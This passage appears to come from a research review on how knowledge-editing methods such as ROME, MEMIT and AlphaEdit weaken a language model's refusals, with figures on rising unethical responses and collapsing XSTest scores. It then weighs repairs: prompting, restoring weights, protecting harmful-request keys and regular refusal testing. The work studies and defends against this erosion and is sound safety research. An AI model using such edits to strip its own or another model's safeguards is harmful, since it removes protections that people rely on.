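Direct tests of repairs are scarce. The closest is a comparison of prompting styles by Hazra and colleagues, who added an instruction to think step by step to the prompts for Llama-2-7B-chat. A harmful ROME edit raised the share of unethical responses on the same topic from 28.5% to 58.7% without the instruction, and from 19.9% to 33.8% with it. For MEMIT, the 7-point increase disappeared when the instruction was added. The instruction seems to have helped both the unedited and the edited model, but a ROME edit still made the model clearly less safe. The instruction also leaves the damaged weights unchanged, so the problem would remain for prompts without it. Suresh and Hariharan suggest that future work test whether this kind of prompting can restore abilities lost to AlphaEdit.

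The simplest repair for a codebook is to delete the entry that interferes with a refusal. With edited weights, a developer would have to restore a saved copy and redo the edits made since.

Another option is to prevent the damage by including harmful requests in what the editor protects. AlphaEdit could add their keys to its Wikipedia sample, RLSEdit could add them to its old facts, and CrispEdit could add refusals to its reference tasks. This would use up some of the free directions and might not cover new kinds of harmful request, but it requires no change to the methods.

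Regular testing would limit how much work a developer has to redo. LLaMA3-8B's XSTest score looked normal at one check and had collapsed by the next, 1,000 edits (ten steps of 100) later. A developer who tested refusals only at the end of a 10,000-edit run would have found the problem at least 4,000 edits after it appeared.
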